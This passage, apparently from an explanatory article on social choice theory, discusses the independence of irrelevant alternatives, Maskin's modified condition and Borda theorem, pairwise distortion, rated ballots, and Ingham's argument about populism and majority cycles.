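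| | Voters judge positions accurately | Voters judge positions with random error |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Borda is right | 69–81% | 49–70% |
| Quasi-minimax is right | 68–84% | 46–70% |
| Both agree and are right | 79–92% of agreements | 65–80% of agreements |
| Quasi-Borda is right when majority vote disagrees | 15–60% | 52–59% |

The last row compares quasi-Borda with a majority vote between the finalists, which uses only the data that IIA allows. Majority vote was the better guide in five of the six set-ups when voters judged accurately, but quasi-Borda was better in all six when they made errors, probably because errors partly cancel out over many comparisons.

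Darlington concludes that we should abandon IIA. The figures show that data about the losing candidates have some value, but on their own those data beat majority vote in only 18 of 36 comparisons. The test also assumes that the central candidate is best. Someone who thinks the majority's choice between two finalists is right by definition would reject that assumption.

Darlington also simulated the removal of a spoiler in 10,000 three-candidate elections with a cycle. The simulation removed the candidate who had lost to the minimax winner, leaving only the rival who beat that winner head to head. That rival would win a recount, but the original winner was the more central of the two in 76% of cases, so the recount would usually have replaced a better candidate with a worse one.

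Outside elections, judgments of fairness can also depend on a third option. In an example by the economist Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Whether either envies the other depends on how each ranks this division against one with the baskets swapped. Suppose we are deciding whether Bob should give Ann some fruit. IIA prevents us from using those rankings, because the swapped division is not one of the two options we are comparing.

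### Maskin's modified condition

Maskin objects that IIA discards evidence of how strongly voters feel. Consider 100 voters in two profiles:

| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 45 ACB, 55 BAC | 45 ABC, 55 BAC |
| Voters preferring A to B | 45 | 45 |
| Borda points for A, B, C | 145, 110, 45 | 145, 155, 0 |
| Borda ordering | ABC | BAC |

IIA forbids this reversal of A and B. But in profile 1, 45 voters rank C between A and B, which suggests that they care more about the difference between A and B than they do in profile 2.

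Suppose a voter values alternatives A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0 in some order, and an observer doesn't know which value belongs to which alternative. If C ranks between A and B, the gap between A and B is 10. If C is last, the gap is 4, and if C is first, it is 6. Maskin proves that the expected gap is larger when C ranks between A and B, provided the observer has no advance information that distinguishes the alternatives. Without further assumptions, the rankings support no other conclusion about strength of preference.

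Modified IIA makes room for this evidence. It applies to any two alternatives and any two profiles in which each voter

- ranks the two alternatives the same way in both profiles, and
- ranks the same number of other alternatives between them in both profiles.

The social ranking of the two alternatives must then be the same in both profiles. Without the second requirement, this would be ordinary IIA.

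Borda may therefore reverse A and B between profiles 1 and 2. Plurality still fails in the Trump election, because Rubio's supporters do not rank him between Kasich and Trump either before or after they move him. IRV fails if Rubio has 35% of first places and Kasich has 25%. Kasich is then eliminated first and Trump wins, but if Rubio's supporters move Rubio to last place, Kasich wins with 60%.

Maskin writes that modified IIA is strong enough to rule out spoilers, but this is true only if a spoiler is defined narrowly, as a candidate who changes the result by taking first-place votes. In profile 1, no voter ranks C first, but B would beat A by 55 to 45 if C withdrew, so C is a spoiler under the removal test. Modified IIA prevents vote splitting, but a candidate's withdrawal can still change the winner.

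Maskin's main theorem is that Borda is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA and six other conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an ordering for every profile of strict rankings.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if voters exchange ballots.
- Neutrality: if we rename the alternatives on every ballot, the result changes only in the names.
- Positive responsiveness: if A rises relative to B on some ballots, A does not fall relative to B in the social ordering, and if they were tied, A moves ahead.
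- Ranking consistency: if separate groups of voters each produce the same strict social ordering, its top alternative also comes first when the groups vote together.
- Continuity: if the shares of voters with each ranking change gradually, A and B must tie before they change places.

The theorem assumes so many voters that only the share holding each ranking matters. Its central idea appears in a profile where a third of the voters hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Suppose the rule put A above B. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, we get the same three rankings in the same shares. By neutrality and anonymity, B must be above C, and a second renaming puts C above A. This is a cycle, so A and B must tie.

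When the shares of the three rankings vary, the BCA voters are still the only ones who prefer B to A, and they always rank C in between. By modified IIA, A and B tie whenever BCA has exactly a third of the votes, however the other voters divide. By positive responsiveness, A is ahead of B when BCA has less than a third and behind B when it has more. Borda gives the same result, because each BCA ballot gives B a two-point lead over A and every other ballot gives A a one-point lead over B.

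The proof for all six rankings also needs ranking consistency and continuity. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs other rules for three candidates that satisfy modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. To see how one of them works, let *p* and *r* be the shares of voters who rank A two places and one place above B, and let *s* and *q* be the shares who rank B two places and one place above A. Borda puts A ahead when

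(2*p* − *q*) + (*r* − 2*s*)

is positive. Gendler's rule multiplies the first bracket by 6 + *p* + *q* and the second by 6 + *r* + *s*. This can reverse the result when the brackets nearly cancel, and ranking consistency excludes it.

*Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends Maskin's theorem to finite electorates. It replaces continuity with the requirement that a small change in voters' preferences should not affect the rule too much.

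Most common rules already meet Maskin's other conditions, so anyone who accepts modified IIA has little choice but Borda. But modified IIA relies on positions on a ballot being honest evidence, and a tactical voter can put C between A and B as easily as a sincere one. Borda also lets one voter who ranks A two places above B cancel out two voters who rank B one place above A. This is a comparison between people, which Arrow wanted to avoid. Maskin notes that the conditions together imply it, though none of them mentions such comparisons.

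### The cost in welfare

*Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion* (Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński, 2024) examines how much an electorate loses if its rule ignores other alternatives when comparing two. It starts with an extreme example. In it, 51% of voters rank A first, B second and a hundred other alternatives below them. The other 49% rank B first, then the hundred, and A last. Pairwise majority puts A above B, although the 49% probably feel far more strongly about the choice. Borda puts B above A.

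Pairwise distortion measures the loss as a ratio. The spatial version adds up the distances from all the voters to each of two alternatives, then divides the total for the alternative that the rule prefers by the smaller total. A ratio of 1 means that the rule prefers an alternative with the smaller total distance. Another version divides the larger total utility by the total utility of the alternative that the rule prefers.

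Pairwise majority loses little on average. Delemazure and colleagues ran simulations with 30 voters and up to 15 alternatives, using random positions on a plane, random utilities and real ratings of bars. Averaged over all pairs, the distortion of pairwise majority was at most a few percent above 1, and it was lower for distances than for utilities. Borda and Copeland did better, and their advantage grew with the number of alternatives. Plurality did worse than pairwise majority, so breaking IIA helps only if the rule uses the extra information well. Borda also did worse than pairwise majority when all positions lay on a line.

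The worst cases are more serious. Suppose half the voters stand exactly at B, and the other half stand midway between A and B and rank A first. If the tie breaks in A's favour, the voters' total distance to A is three times their total distance to B. This is the highest distortion pairwise majority can have on a line. The next table gives the highest distortion for three rules when the other alternatives are in the most and least helpful positions.

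| Rule | 3 alternatives, most helpful | 3 alternatives, least helpful | 11 alternatives, most helpful | 11 alternatives, least helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Borda | 2 | 5 | 1.2 | 21 |
| Plurality | 3 | No limit | 3 | No limit |

With *m* alternatives, the Borda figure is (*m* + 1)/(*m* − 1) when the alternatives are evenly spaced from A to B, and 2*m* − 1 when almost all of them are clustered at one point. Delemazure and colleagues consider even spacing more natural.

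These figures all depend on adding up distances or utilities across people, which Arrow thought made no sense. Someone who agrees with him can deny that IIA does any measurable harm, while someone who accepts such sums might prefer to ask voters directly how strong their preferences are.

### Rated ballots

On a rated ballot, each voter grades every candidate, for example from 0 to 10 or from "poor" to "excellent". A voter who calls A good and B acceptable ranks them in the same order as one who calls A good and B terrible, but their grades differ. Rated ballots fall outside Arrow's theorem because they record this extra information.

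The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates IIA for grades by requiring that the social ranking of A and B depend only on the grades voters give them. With an odd number of voters, ranking candidates by their median grade satisfies this version and the restated forms of Arrow's other conditions. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem does not cover graded ballots.

The escape works only if voters keep the same grades when the list of candidates changes. Suppose five voters each give 10 to their favourite and 0 to the candidate they like least:

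| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Two voters | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Two voters | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 24 |
| Median | 4 | 9 | 2 |

B wins on both totals and medians. If C withdraws and the other grades stay the same, B still wins. But if the voters again use the whole scale, the first three give A 10 and B 0, and the last two do the opposite. A then wins by 30 points to 20, and A's median is 10 while B's is 0.

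The rule has not broken the restated condition, since the grades for A and B changed. But no voter changed their mind about which of the two is better, so C is a spoiler in the ordinary sense. If voters always rescale like this, a contest between two candidates is a majority vote, and cycles make spoilers unavoidable again. Voters also have a tactical reason to rescale, because if the highest total wins, a voter who gives A 4 and B 0 uses less than half of the available influence.

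Voters must therefore judge each candidate against a fixed standard for independence to hold. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed majority judgment, insist that voters share a "common language" of grades. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if voters may set very different thresholds for each grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close variant of Arrow's theorem applies.

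Even when voters grade by fixed standards, majority judgment can elect a candidate when most voters prefer another. In an example from Darlington, five voters give A grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and give B grades of 2, 3, 4, 1 and 1, respectively. A wins because its median grade is 3 and B's is 2, but three of the five voters prefer B. In Darlington's simulations, when a majority vote and majority judgment chose different finalists, the majority vote chose the more central one 55% to 84% of the time, depending on the set-up.

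### Independence and the will of the people

The political scientist William Riker drew a much broader conclusion from Arrow's theorem. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that it undermines populism, the view that a democracy's laws and policies ought to express the will of the people. He supported this partly with historical cases that he took to be majority cycles. Mackie replied that cycles are rare, as did Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues, and the surveys and ballot records support that claim.

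Ingham (2018) argues in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* that this reply misses the point even if cycles never occur. Ingham's populist holds that an election result is legitimate only if the people consider it no worse than any other feasible result. On the simplest reading, the people prefer A to B when a majority does.

Ingham then imagines an election that meets the highest democratic standards, with well-informed voters, honest candidates and an accurate count. B wins under Borda, but one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. By the populist's principle, B's victory is illegitimate, and a victory for A or C would be too. Yet nobody has done anything wrong, so it seems at least one of these results should be legitimate.

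The populist cannot defend the principle by pointing out that such an election is improbable, because the principle is about what legitimacy requires, not what usually happens. Philosophers routinely test moral principles against unlikely cases, and this one is not especially strange. Real electorates already include a few people who rank the moderate candidate last, and the example only requires more of them. The populist could say that the principle does not apply to cycles, but Ingham considers this ad hoc, because democracy's special claim to legitimacy arises when people disagree.

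The argument is effective against a principle meant to cover every possible election. It is weaker against the more modest populist view that a candidate preferred by majorities to every rival should win, and that a fair procedure should decide elections with no such candidate. The rarity of cycles matters for this view because it means that such a candidate nearly always exists. Ingham also accepts that rarity matters to a different worry, that cycles would make majority decisions unstable.

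Defining the popular will by a higher threshold does not solve the populist's problem. If the people prefer A to B only when at least three-quarters of voters do, the four rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC still produce a cycle. In general, if *q* out of *n* voters must agree and *q* is less than *n*, a cycle is possible once there are at least 1/(1 − *q*/*n*) candidates.

Borda solves this problem, as Ingham concedes, because it always gives at least one top candidate. The mathematician Donald Saari has defended Borda as an account of the popular will. But if Borda defines the popular will, the people's preference between A and B can change even when no person's preference between them has. Ingham doubts that anyone means this by the will of the people, because saying that the people prefer A to B describes their attitudes to A and B. Someone who uses Borda only to choose winners can accept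 this objection, since a fair way to fill a post need not reveal a collective preference.
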